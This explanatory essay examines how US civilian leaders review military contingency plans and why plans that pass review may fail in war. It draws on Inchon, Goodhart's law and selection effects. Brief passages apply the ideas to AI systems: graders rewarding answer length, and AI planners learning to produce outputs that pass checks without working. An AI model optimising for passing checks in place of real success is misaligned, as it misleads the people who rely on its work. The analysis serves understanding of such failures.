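# Military plans that pass civilian review and military plans that work

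## How civilian leaders review military plans

In the United States, military staffs write contingency plans for how the armed forces would respond to a war, a disaster or another event that may never happen. The Secretary of Defense, a civilian, approves these plans or sends them back for more work. Reviewers can't test a plan in a real war beforehand, so they read it, question the officers who wrote it, and look at the results of calculations and simulated battles.

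A plan can pass civilian review and still fail. Suppose a commander must put 4,000 soldiers and their vehicles on an allied island within ten days of a warning, and plans to send them by ship to the island's one large port. The Secretary asks whether the ships exist, whether the ally will open the port, and what happens if the ally's permission comes a day late. The commander answers each question well, and the Secretary approves the plan. Two years later the warning comes. The enemy mines the harbor mouth, clearing the mines delays the ships by four days, and 1,600 soldiers are still at sea when the ten days run out.

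### The terms, on the island plan

The planner is whoever writes the plan. Here that is the commander's staff, though it could be an AI system or officers working with one. The reviewer is the civilian leader or official who questions the plan and approves or returns it.

An assumption is something unproven that planners treat as true so that planning can continue. One obvious assumption in the island plan is that the ally will open its port on the day of the warning. No one can prove this in peacetime, but the staff cannot work out a timetable without it.

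Planners give decision-makers a choice of ways to carry out the mission, each called a course of action. One course of action is to send everything by sea. Another is to fly the soldiers to the island's airfield with only their lighter vehicles, which is faster but delivers a weaker force.

A sensitivity test checks how a plan's predicted result changes when its inputs change. Suppose the voyage takes three days and the port can unload 800 soldiers a day with their vehicles. Unloading takes five days, so the last soldier lands on day 8, two days before the deadline. Each day that permission is late delays the last landing by a day, so the plan still works if permission is two days late and fails if it is three days late. It also fails if the port can unload only 500 soldiers a day. A staff that tests only a one-day delay can truthfully report that the plan still works, but that test doesn't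 show that a three-day delay would make it fail.

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and an adjudicator (a person, a rulebook or an AI) determines the results. An officer playing the enemy might think to lay mines, and the adjudicator might rule that clearing them takes four days, which moves the last landing to day 12. The same plan succeeds if the enemy player is less inventive or the adjudicator allows only one day for clearing mines.

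### From guidance to approval

The Department of Defense's *Plan Review and Approval Process* (2020) sets out the procedure, which begins with guidance from the reviewers. At least every two years, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, a civilian, prepares planning guidance, which goes to the Secretary and then to the President for approval. In it, the civilians rank the contingencies, state what forces planners may count on, and name the end-states, the conditions that should hold when the operation is over. They also give planners some of their assumptions, including what allies will do. Later, the Under Secretary's office checks that the finished plan agrees with the assumptions the Secretary has approved. If the assumption that an ally will open a port came from the guidance, planners and reviewers have little reason to question it.

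A combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for a region such as the Pacific or a function such as transport, then has their staff write the plan. The plan typically goes through three steps, each with one or more meetings or exchanges of letters. A Deputy Assistant Secretary and the Under Secretary hold their own reviews before the Secretary does.

At the first step, mission analysis, civilians and officers try to agree on what the problem is. They go over the proposed mission, what the enemy is likely to do, which statements about the situation are facts and which are assumptions, and what would count as success. The Secretary can order the staff to develop more options while the plan is still easy to change.

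The next step is concept approval. The Secretary sees the courses of action the staff considered, the forces and timelines each needs, the decisions the Secretary and the President would have to make during the operation, and the level of risk. The Secretary then validates that the chosen course follows policy, that its assumptions are reasonable, and that it would solve the strategic problem "if successfully executed". This validation confirms that success would be worth having, but leaves the chance of success to a separate judgment about risk.

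The third step, plan approval, is the most thorough of the three. It covers ways of reducing risk, the danger of escalation, the readiness of the forces, and whether the plan competes with other plans for the same forces. Transport and supply must be feasible even "when operating under adversarial conditions", so a careful reviewer of the island plan can ask about mines. The Under Secretary can recommend approval, approval with specified changes, or another review after the planners incorporate further guidance. The Secretary then signs the plan to confirm that the planners followed the guidance and that the risk is acceptable. The Department of Defense also describes this step as an agreement between civilians and officers that the plan is strategically feasible, and executable, acceptable and complete enough to prepare the department to offer military options and respond to the crisis.

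An older document has more about who sits in the room. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Management and Review of Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP)-Tasked Plans* (2011) describes the system of in-progress reviews, meetings at which a commander shows the Secretary a plan while it is still unfinished. There were four: one on the mission and its assumptions, one on the concept, one on the final plan, and a later one to decide whether an approved plan still held good. For plans that went to the Secretary in person, the commander had to take part. The others who generally came were:

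- the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's senior officer), the Vice Chairman or the director of the Joint Staff, with the Joint Staff's heads of operations and of plans
- the Under Secretaries for policy and for intelligence
- the department's top lawyer
- the civilian officials responsible for plans and for the region in question

Preparation for a final review began about thirteen weeks ahead, and seven of those weeks went to written comments from across the department. The commander's staff then briefed the Joint Chiefs, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for plans a month before the meeting, and the Under Secretary two weeks before it. When the Secretary saw the slides, several of the other people at the table had already seen them. These rehearsals let planners fix real faults and learn which questions to expect.

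Joint Publication 5-0, the armed forces' main planning doctrine, has kept much the same framework. Its current edition is dated 1 July 2025, and the Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning*, a course syllabus for early 2026, lists its four planning functions as strategic guidance analysis, concept development, plan development and plan evaluation. The 2017 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, added a requirement that combatant commands offer several feasible options for senior leaders to choose between. According to the syllabus, Air Force officers learn a seven-step process in which the staff wargames its courses of action at step four, after developing them and before comparing them. A colleague of the planners usually plays the enemy. Civilian agencies could join later. The 2011 instruction lists wargames among the ways to involve them, and names the State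 Department and the CIA among the possible partners.

### The tests a plan has to meet

Many organizations submitted written comments, including the military services, the other combatant commands, the Secretary's own office, and the intelligence and logistics agencies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave these reviewers five tests from Joint Publication 5-0.

| Test | What the plan has to show |
|---|---|
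| Adequate | The concept can accomplish the mission and stays within the guidance; its assumptions are reasonable and valid |
| Feasible | The available resources are enough, in the time the plan allows |
| Acceptable | The plan is proportional, lawful and worth its expected cost, at a tolerable risk to the mission |
| Complete | It covers every assigned task, with forces, deployment, supply, timing, and criteria for success and for stopping |
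| Compliant | It follows joint doctrine as far as possible |

A reader can settle the last two tests largely from the document itself. To judge feasibility, a staff has to do calculations about ships and ports, which it can do well in peacetime if the inputs are right. Adequacy comes closest to measuring whether the plan would work, and it depends most on guesses about what an enemy will do.

Commenters sorted their objections into three grades. An "execution-critical" comment described a deficiency that might prevent the plan from being executed as written, and a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank had to back it. The planning staff had fifteen working days to reply to each one. The Joint Staff's plans directorate could downgrade such a comment after discussing it with the office that had raised it.

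Joint doctrine customarily treats an assumption as valid if it is logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. The assumption of an open port easily meets these conditions, since allies do open ports and the staff cannot plan the sea route without one. But an assumption can meet all three conditions and still have a fair chance of turning out false. The 2011 instruction addressed that danger separately by requiring commanders to discuss with the Secretary the risk that a required assumption would fail to become fact before or during the operation, and to return to the question at the concept review. The Secretary should therefore have heard how a closed port would affect the island plan, though it was up to the people in the meeting to decide how complete and how long a closure to consider.

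### Why Congress gave civilians a part

The legal basis for civilian review is Title 10 of the United States Code, which provides for written civilian guidance on how commanders prepare and review contingency plans, and for the Under Secretary's help in that work. The contingency-planning mandate dates from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganized the whole Defense Department after a series of failures.

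The Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30*, a 2016 report, describes three military failures. In 1980 a raid to free American hostages in Tehran broke down at a desert rendezvous called Desert One, and eight Americans died. The units had trained separately, met for the first time in the desert, and carried incompatible radios. In 1983 the Army and Navy invaded Grenada without coordinating their assault plans; troops navigated with tourist maps, and Navy aircraft hit an American brigade headquarters. That October a bomb killed 241 servicemen in Beirut, where the commander nominally in charge had limited authority to improve the Marines' security. Congress concluded that the chain of command needed repair, that the separate services had too much influence, and that civilian leaders were getting poor military advice.

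The complaint about advice bears most directly on plan review. An official who relies on the planners to judge their own plan cannot tell a good plan from one that is confidently presented. An outsider could also have found several of the faults at Desert One and Grenada by asking simple questions, such as who commanded on the ground and whether the radios worked together. This supports civilian review, even when the reviewer knows no more about war than the officers do.

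Putting the mandate into practice took time. GAO's *Defense Reorganization* (1991) found that the department's guidance was consistent with the act, but that only one of the three planning cycles begun since 1986, the 1989 cycle, was complete. The 1990 guidance went to the White House but was never approved, because the world was changing too fast.

### Dunkin's case for reviewing early

Dunkin (2017), in *Where Rumsfeld Got It Right*, written while he was a student at the Naval War College, argues that before 2005 civilian leaders reviewed military plans too late to change them much. Under what he calls closed-circuit planning, a staff could spend two years on a plan, and civilian leaders became involved only at the end, often with one option and little time to change it. His main example is the plan for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which contained outdated intelligence and assumptions and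 offered too few alternatives. The United States went to war with it anyway because a rewrite would have taken months. In 2005, Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made in-progress reviews a central part of a new planning system.

Dunkin thinks the first review is the most useful because it happens before the staff has spent months on one concept. The Secretary can correct an assumption or ask for different options. In the same meeting, the commander can tell the Secretary that the forces offered will not achieve the objective at the risk the Secretary is willing to take. On this view, a review is a discussion in which both sides may change their minds, rather than a test that the planner passes or fails.

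The review process then became overloaded. Over three years, the number of plans due for briefing to the Secretary rose by 50 percent in the most detailed category and by 267 percent in the next most detailed, while the Secretary chaired fewer and fewer of the sessions. In January 2016 the department told commanders to continue planning without in-progress reviews. Dunkin wanted the Secretary to bring them back for the top-priority plans, and the 2020 instruction made staged reviews standard again.

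His evidence that the reviews are valuable is weaker than his account of their decline. It comes largely from the opinions of people in the system, including a respondent to a 2008 survey who was glad that plans reached the Secretary sooner and speakers at a 2015 conference who said that reviews had improved dialogue between civilians and officers. They were well placed to judge the dialogue, but their opinions are weaker evidence that the plans themselves improved. In the Iraq case, a bad plan was carried out without this kind of review, but that can't show how a reviewed plan would have done.

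### Few plans ever meet an enemy

War could in principle show whether a plan works, but contingency plans are written for hypothetical situations and are rarely carried out. Outsiders can't easily count how many the armed forces have ever executed, because the department confines plans to people with a critical role in producing, approving or executing them. Still, the system seems to be designed for plans that are not executed. Under the 2011 rules, most contingency plans came up for review again within eighteen months of their last approval, so such a plan could last nine years and face at least six more reviews without being used. At each review the commander recommended whether to refine, adapt, terminate or execute the plan, and only execution would test it against an enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave such plans two purposes, first to keep up a continuous discussion of a threat and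 second to be executed "when directed". Dunkin also records a growth in detailed plans, which the number of wars did not come close to matching.

Even a war may not show clearly whether a plan worked. Dunkin counts at least four revisions to US strategic objectives in Iraq in two years, so a planner could always reply that the plan had been written for a different objective. For most plans, the reviewer's decision is the only judgment ever made, and it comes soon, while the planners are still in their posts. The officers who wrote the island plan would quite possibly have moved to other posts before anyone mined the harbor.

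## What it means for a plan to pass and for a plan to work

A plan passes when the reviewer approves it, and the approval is signed and dated. A plan works if it is likely to achieve its stated aim, with the stated resources and losses, against an enemy who reacts. Even the outcome of a war is only weak evidence of whether the plan works, because a plan with an 80 percent chance of success fails one time in five, and a poor plan sometimes succeeds by luck.

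Some plans would fail even under their own assumptions, because the ships don't exist or someone added up the days wrong. A careful reviewer can find those faults in the documents. A fragile plan is harder to catch because it works under its stated conditions and fails only when they change in plausible ways. The island plan is fragile because mines in one harbor are enough to defeat it.

Passing and working can combine in four ways, shown here with different plans for the island mission:

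| | The plan works | The plan does not work |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves it | The force goes by sea, with spare ships and a second harbor ready | The force goes by sea and depends on one port |
| The reviewer sends it back | The force lands over several small beaches, which looks slow and untidy on paper but is hard for the enemy to block | The force needs more ships than the navy has |

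Approving a plan that fails leads to deaths when war comes. Sending back a plan that works also does harm, but the harm is much harder to see because nobody carries out a rejected plan and sees it succeed. A Secretary who cared only about never approving a fragile plan could send back every plan, which would leave the country with none.

### Inchon, a plan that reviewed badly

The American landing at Inchon, Korea, on 15 September 1950 is the famous example of a plan that looked bad but worked. North Korea had invaded the South in June and pushed the American and South Korean forces into a corner around the port of Pusan. General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Far East, wanted to land at Inchon, far behind the enemy's front, and take nearby Seoul, because most of the North's road and rail lines to the front ran through that area.

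*Operation Chromite*, an account of the planning from the US Army's official history, records what Navy and Marine officers had against the place:

- The tide rose and fell by more than thirty feet, and at low water the harbor was mud too soft to walk on. Ships and landing craft had about three hours around each high tide, and troops ashore would then wait about twelve hours for the next one.
- The tides were high enough only from 15 to 18 September. The next chance was in mid-October, when the seas might be too rough.
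- The main channel was narrow and twisting, and mines would have made the approach virtually impossible.
- The Marines would have to climb seawalls twelve to fourteen feet high into a built-up city, with a fortified island commanding the harbor.

Time was short as well. According to *The Importance of Professionalism*, Army doctrine at the time required 160 days to take an amphibious landing from conception to execution. MacArthur's staff had about eight weeks after he ordered detailed plans. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Chromite* notes that the corps headquarters that would run the operation was formed only 20 days before it began. MacArthur's planners had recommended waiting until 15 October.

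On 23 August two members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff heard the plan in Tokyo. Naval officers spent nearly an hour on the difficulties, and Rear Admiral James Doyle, who would command the attack force, concluded that the landing was not impossible but that he did not recommend it. MacArthur then argued for the plan from the North Korean army's position and its exposed supply lines, without mentioning the hazards. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan on 28 August, asked MacArthur on 7 September to reconsider it, and gave final approval the next day after President Truman had agreed. A week later the Marines "readily defeated the weak, stunned North Korean defenders", according to *Crossing the Parallel*, a later chapter of the official history.

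The Inchon plan passed even though the objections raised in its review were accurate. The Joint Chiefs gave way largely because MacArthur insisted and was closer to the war than they were.

Inchon doesn't show that reviewers should trust bold commanders. People remember it because it succeeded. Gambles that reviewers stopped left no result to remember, so famous successes are a poor sample of the plans that alarmed reviewers. MacArthur was right that there would be few defenders, which is evidence of good judgment. But his plan also depended on the enemy leaving open a channel it could have mined. One landing can't show whether Inchon was a working plan that looked bad on paper or a fragile plan that met good conditions.

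### Political judgment and prediction

Someone might object that passing and working aren't separate. War serves policy, so a plan that political leaders will not accept doesn't work, whatever it might do on the battlefield. On this view, a Secretary's approval is part of what makes a plan good.

Much of this is true. A working plan is defined by a stated aim and a stated cost, and in a democracy civilians have the authority to set both and to decide how much risk of failure to accept. If the President thinks the island isn't worth 4,000 soldiers' lives, a brilliant plan for holding it is useless, and no officer can prove the President wrong by calculation.

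But once the aim and the limits are fixed, whether the plan will meet them is a prediction, and the Secretary's authority doesn't make a prediction true. The island plan raises questions of both sorts:

| Question | What kind of question it is |
|---|---|
| Is the island worth fighting for? | A decision for civilians |
| Would a 30 percent chance of failure be tolerable? | A decision for civilians |
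| Is the chance of failure in fact 30 percent? | A prediction |
| Will the soldiers be ashore by day 10 if the enemy mines the harbor? | A prediction |

The Joint Chiefs' message to MacArthur on 7 September 1950 addressed both the consequences of failure and the chance of success. MacArthur had committed almost all the reserves in Korea, nearly every available unit at home had already gone to him, and newly called National Guard divisions would need at least four months to arrive. If the landing failed, all the forces in Korea would be in grave danger. His superiors were entitled to decide whether to take that risk, and Truman could properly have refused it even if MacArthur had the odds exactly right. The Joint Chiefs also doubted that the landing would succeed, but MacArthur had better information about that. His reply was mostly prediction. He told them there was "no question in my mind"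 that the operation was feasible.

The two kinds of question overlap where politics affects the result. An ally's parliament may not open the port, and a long war may lose public support before the plan is finished. Civilian leaders may well know more about these things than the planners do, and when they do, their doubts are good evidence about whether the plan will work. But they are still making predictions, and the port may be shut even if the Secretary was confident that the ally would open it.

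When a Secretary signs a plan because its risk seems acceptable, the decision is only as sound as the estimate of that risk. The rest of this section is about that estimate. The civilians' right to choose aims, costs and risks is not in dispute here.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that review can teach planners to write plans that pass and fail has five premises:

1. Reviewers seldom see whether a plan succeeds before they approve it.
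2. They therefore approve plans on the strength of checks, such as reasonable assumptions, results that hold up when conditions change, and success in wargames.
3. Some plans that would fail in war can meet those checks.
4. Planners respond to approval. Staffs repeat, reward and copy whatever gets approved, whether or not anyone intends it. This tendency is called selection pressure.
5. The response makes failing plans better at passing by more than it makes plans better at working.

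If all five hold, a growing share of approved plans will fail.

The first two premises follow from how the review system runs. There are partial exceptions, since units can rehearse and ships can practice unloading. Before Inchon, Navy teams made trial landings at another site about twenty miles to the south and found its beaches better than Inchon's. But a rehearsal tests only part of a plan and cannot include the enemy's actual decisions.

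The third premise is easy to accept, because the island plan is an example of it, but it is weak when taken alone. It means only that review is sometimes wrong, as every kind of inspection is. The fourth premise is also modest, because a staff that has had a plan sent back knows why and is unlikely to ignore the reason next time.

Most disagreement will probably be about the fifth. When a reviewer asks what happens if the port closes, the staff has a reason to find a second port, which would make the plan more likely both to pass and to work. But the staff could also spend the same week preparing a better answer about the first port. The choice depends on how the staff divides its effort between substance and presentation, which a later section covers.

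Theory gives some reason to expect both outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that pursues an imperfect stand-in for what people want. When the agent's capabilities are limited enough, this can produce better results than people have now. A sufficiently capable agent, however, produces a catastrophe unless the stand-in contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. Plan review differs greatly from that model, but the comparison suggests that a set of checks could work well for years and then badly once planners became much better at meeting them.

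The conclusion is also about change over time, so it doesn't imply that a country would do better with no review. The numerical examples below show how review can get worse and still be worth having.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The fifth premise applies Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems are rewarded for scoring well on it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

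*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure and a goal can differ, all of which go by the name Goodhart's law. In the paper's setup, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a measure of it, and permits whatever scores above some threshold. Plan review fits this setup closely. The goal is a working plan, the measure is how the plan does on the checks, and the threshold is the acceptance criterion, which is what the reviewer must see in a plan to approve it.

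The simplest form is regressional Goodhart. Every measure contains some error, so choosing the plans with the highest scores also means choosing plans whose errors were favorable. If ten staffs each guess how fast a port can unload, the plan with the fastest timetable probably comes from a good staff, but that staff probably also guessed too high. This happens even when no one behaves badly, and Manheim and Garrabrant say it can't be avoided with any inexact measure.

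Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a measure outside the range where it was informative. Among ordinary plans, those that use more ships get soldiers ashore sooner. A staff that keeps adding ships ends up sending twelve to a harbor with room for three. The spreadsheet still shows faster unloading because its formula came from plans with two or three ships, but in the harbor the ships block one another. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of AI agents, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behavior changes sharply at a point nobody has observed.

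In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure, but the goal doesn't improve as a result. Suppose long lists of assumptions have tended to accompany good plans because large, experienced staffs produce both. If the Secretary then orders every staff to list at least forty assumptions, and they all comply honestly, the length of the list no longer indicates the quality of the plan. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in AI systems that learn to grade answers. If informative answers tend to be long, a grader may learn to reward length, and picking the answers it scores highest then produces longer answers that are no better.

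Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. A commander who wants more ships and knows that the Secretary likes short timetables can write a plan that meets the timetable only if he gets the ships. The Secretary picks the fastest plan and gives him the ships. A reward can also create the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. If officers earn promotions for getting forces to the island by day 10, a staff may start counting soldiers as arrived when their ship enters the harbor, which improves the arrival date without getting them ashore any sooner.

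These variants can occur together, and they need different corrections. Reviewers who know how large the errors usually are can correct for regressional Goodhart by trusting high scores less, but this doesn't help when a staff has changed what "arrived" means.

### The best of a hundred plans

The regressional variant is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose the true quality of 100 plans follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer sees only a score for each plan, which is its quality plus an error drawn independently from the same bell curve. The errors average zero, so the reviewer is not biased. The reviewer approves the plan with the highest score.

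If a score is the sum of quality and error, and the two vary independently on bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the scores form a wider bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and the winner's true quality is about 1.8 above the mean.

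The same calculation works for other numbers of plans:

| Plans compared | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner | Average quality of the truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

A Secretary who takes the score of 3.5 at face value will be disappointed by a quality of 1.8. That quality is still better than about 96 percent of plans, and picking at random would give 0 on average. Choosing by score therefore helped, and so did comparing more plans, even though the disappointment grew with every row of the table. Better checks also help. Halving the errors would raise the true quality of the winner of 100 to about 2.2.

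Smith and Winkler named this kind of disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased. The effect is large with only three options, which is about as many courses of action as a Secretary might see. If three options are equally good, the chosen one will fall short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation errors. If the options are really one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time, but the chosen option still falls short by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

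Their remedy is to adjust each estimate before choosing, using Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with what one already knew. In the example of 100 plans, this means halving every score. But to know that halving is right, the reviewer must know that quality and error vary by equal amounts. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a lecture on the subject, asks where such probabilities would come from. A company that drills many oil wells can compare its forecasts with the results, but a defense department has very few executed plans to learn from. Its reviewer knows that the best-looking plan is probably worse than it looks, but has little idea how much worse.

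### When large errors are common

The example is reassuring partly because its errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A plan can score 3.5 by being good and having a favorable error, at about 1.8 each, or by being average and having an error of 3.5. The first combination is more than twenty times as likely as the second, so a high score is good evidence of quality.

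Suppose an error in a transport spreadsheet adds ten points to the score of one of the 100 plans. That plan will almost certainly win. The error is unrelated to the plan's quality, so the winner's expected quality is 0, the same as for a plan picked at random.

Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme value shrinks so slowly that a large enough sample is likely to contain a huge error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a judge who accepts everything that scores above a pass mark and keeps raising the mark. They prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and sufficiently more prone to extremes than quality is, the average quality of what passes falls back to the average of everything submitted. In nearly every case, a top score is then the result of a single enormous error. If extreme errors are as rare as in a bell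 curve, and errors are still independent of quality, the average quality of what passes keeps rising with the mark for as long as better candidates exist.

A reviewer who demands higher scores from plans that already score well can end up with worse plans. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality.

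It's hard to say how closely plan review resembles this. One wrong assumption can change the predicted result of an entire campaign, so very large errors seem quite possible. But a review's score is capped, because no plan can do better than meet every test. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the score prevents the catastrophic result, though a cap can hide real differences between options. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also finds that picking the best of a limited number of AI outputs avoids the severe form of the failure for some kinds of heavy-tailed score. A Secretary who chooses among three courses of action is unlikely to encounter a one-in-a-thousand error, but a computer that drafts thousands of plans and submits the highest-scoring one probably will.

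Independence is probably the more doubtful assumption for military plans. A staff can raise a plan's score by removing the spare ships, which makes the plan cheaper and simpler on paper but weaker in war. Even milder links between error and quality can do damage. Suppose reviewers judge excellent and terrible plans accurately and make large errors only about middling ones. Kwa and colleagues use a case like this to show that selection can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. As the pass mark rises, middling plans that the reviewers happened to overrate make up more and more of those approved.

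### When failing plans get better at passing

So far the plans have stayed the same and only the choice among them has mattered. The second example lets the planners respond.

Suppose half of all plans work, and a review passes 90 percent of the plans that work and 30 percent of those that don't. Out of 100 plans, it passes 45 that work and 15 that don't, so 75 percent of the plans it passes work. Without a review, the figure would be 50 percent.

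Over several years the planners learn which questions come up and what a good answer sounds like. Failing plans now pass 70 percent of the time, and nothing else changes. The review still approves 45 working plans, but the number of failing plans it approves has risen to 35, so only 56 percent of approved plans work. Total approvals have risen from 60 to 80, which the department might easily mistake for progress. The review is still slightly better than no review, but a Secretary who remembers the old percentage will trust it far too much.

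| | Plans that work, of 100 | Working plans approved | Failing plans approved | Share of approved plans that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Failing plans learn to pass | 50 | 45 | 35 | 56% |
| Failing plans learn to pass, and more plans work | 70 | 63 | 21 | 75% |

The last row shows the case that the fifth premise has to rule out. Suppose the same years of questioning also teach staffs to write better plans, so that 70 in 100 work. The two effects then cancel, so three-quarters of approved plans work, as at the start, and the country has 63 approved plans that work instead of 45. Approval becomes a less reliable sign that a plan works if fewer than 70 in 100 do, and a more reliable one if more do. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get because someone would have to know which plans work.

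### Selection, learning and deceit

Approved plans can include more bad ones than the reviewer expects, for three reasons. The first is selection, in which the planners do nothing differently but the reviewer's choice favors plans with lucky errors, as in the example of the hundred plans. Selection can also happen before review, as when a staff wargames many versions of a plan and submits the one that did best.

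Economists have debated how much selection explains why roads and railways tend to cost more and carry fewer people than their promoters forecast. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues blamed deliberate misrepresentation. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that selection can produce the same pattern even when every forecast is honest and unbiased, because governments tend to build the projects whose forecasts were too favorable. In their examples the bias could be substantial, but the ratio of benefits to costs was still a useful way to choose projects. Their result doesn't clear any particular promoter of lying, but it means that disappointing results alone don't prove a lie.

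Learning differs from selection because the plans themselves change. An officer copies the layout, assumptions and phrasing of the last plan the Secretary approved, and may sincerely believe that good plans look like this. Training that rewards approved outputs can change an AI system in a similar way, without any person or machine intending to mislead. Learning takes repeated rounds of review, whereas selection has its full effect the first time a reviewer compares two plans.

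A planner is deceitful if he knows that the plan is weaker than it appears and hides this. Reviewers can find it hard to distinguish deceit from confidence. On 8 September 1950 MacArthur assured the Joint Chiefs that all his commanders and staff officers, "without exception", were enthusiastic about Inchon and confident of success. Two weeks earlier his senior Navy and Marine officers had met privately and sent a general to argue for a different beach. They had since dropped the idea and were preparing for Inchon, and an Army officer just back from the Far East reported that nearly everyone involved was confident. MacArthur may have been exaggerating, or he may have believed every word. The Joint Chiefs had to decide within a day and could not tell which from his message.

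## Assumptions and sensitivity tests as grounds for approval

A Secretary who reviews a contingency plan in peacetime can judge it by more than the planner's confidence, including a list of the plan's assumptions and the results of sensitivity tests. Both help catch bad plans, but a plan can rest on reasonable assumptions, pass every test the staff ran, and still be likely to fail.

### Conditions missing from the list

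When the island plan states that the ally will open its port, the Secretary can ask how likely that is and what happens otherwise. The plan also depends on the harbor being free of mines, but doesn't say so. The Secretary would have to think of mines unprompted, which takes some knowledge of harbors and of the enemy. The staff may not be hiding anything. Officers can write a complete timetable without thinking of mines, so they never notice that they have assumed there are none. A list of assumptions covers only the doubts that the staff already had. A later section covers omissions in briefs written by AI systems.

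A plan can also present a doubtful condition as a fact. "The port unloads 800 soldiers a day" may be true in peacetime, when the cranes work and the local dockers are on shift, but in a war it is a forecast. A reviewer working through the list of assumptions could easily miss it.

Planners can also turn a doubtful condition into someone else's job. Suppose the plan states that the ally's navy will keep the harbor clear of mines. The Secretary can confirm that the ally has accepted the task, but the plan depends on the ally's success, and the ally may have only three old minesweepers. The American staff has little reason to study the minesweepers, because clearing the harbor is no longer its task.

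### Ten likely conditions

Even a complete and honest list of assumptions can mislead a reviewer, who tends to judge them one by one although the plan needs all of them to hold. Suppose a plan depends on ten independent conditions, each 95 percent likely. Each would easily pass as a valid assumption under joint doctrine, but the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, each condition would have to be about 99 percent likely.

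The staff then runs a sensitivity test and lowers one condition to 85 percent:

| What changes | Chance of each condition | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ten at 95% | 60% |
| One condition gets worse | Nine at 95%, one at 85% | 54% |
| One condition gets a little worse still | Nine at 95%, one at 80% | 50% |
| A common cause makes all ten worse | Ten at 80% | 11% |

The staff could repeat the 85 percent test on each of the ten conditions, get 54 percent every time, and truthfully report that no single setback changes the result much. The plan then looks robust, but a single event, such as a war that starts in the storm season, could delay the ships, slow the unloading and ground the aircraft together. If it lowers every condition to 80 percent, the plan's chance of success falls to about 11 percent. If such an event has a one in five chance of happening, and the conditions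 otherwise stay at 95 percent, the plan's overall chance is about 50 percent.

Links between conditions can raise or lower the chance that all of them hold. If ten conditions are each 95 percent likely, the chance that all ten hold can be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent, depending on how they are linked. It is 95 percent if they always hold or fail together. A reviewer who knows only the ten separate figures can't tell where in that range the chance falls.

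### Which inputs, how far, and together or apart

Whoever runs a sensitivity test chooses which inputs to vary, over what range, and whether to vary them one at a time or together, and any of these choices can make a fragile plan look sound.

The island plan shows why it matters whether inputs change together. The voyage takes three days, and 4,000 soldiers have to be ashore by day 10. The table gives the day on which the last soldier lands:

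| Soldiers unloaded per day | Permission on time | 1 day late | 2 days late | 3 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 | Day 11 |
| 700 | Day 9 | Day 10 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
| 600 | Day 10 | Day 11 | Day 12 | Day 13 |
| 500 | Day 11 | Day 12 | Day 13 | Day 14 |

A staff that changes one input at a time sees only the top row and the left-hand column. The plan succeeds in five of those seven cases, but in only one of the other nine, where permission is late and the port is slow. A careful reader could add up the delays by hand in this example, but nobody can do that for a campaign model with hundreds of inputs.

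The usual method, changing one input at a time, misses a share of the possible combinations that grows quickly with the number of inputs. With two inputs, the possible combinations form a square with the staff's best guess at the center. The method tests points on a cross through the center, and the cross fits inside a circle that touches the four sides. That circle covers 79 percent of the square and leaves out the corners, where both inputs are far from the best guess. With three inputs, a ball covers 52 percent of a cube. With ten, the equivalent shape covers 0.25 percent, and Saltelli (2016), a specialist in sensitivity analysis, concludes that the method leaves the other 99.75 percent of combinations unexplored.

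That figure measures combinations of inputs, not how likely they are. If inputs usually stay near the best guess and vary independently, the corners, where several inputs are far from it at once, are rare. They matter in war because an enemy is trying to make several things go wrong together.

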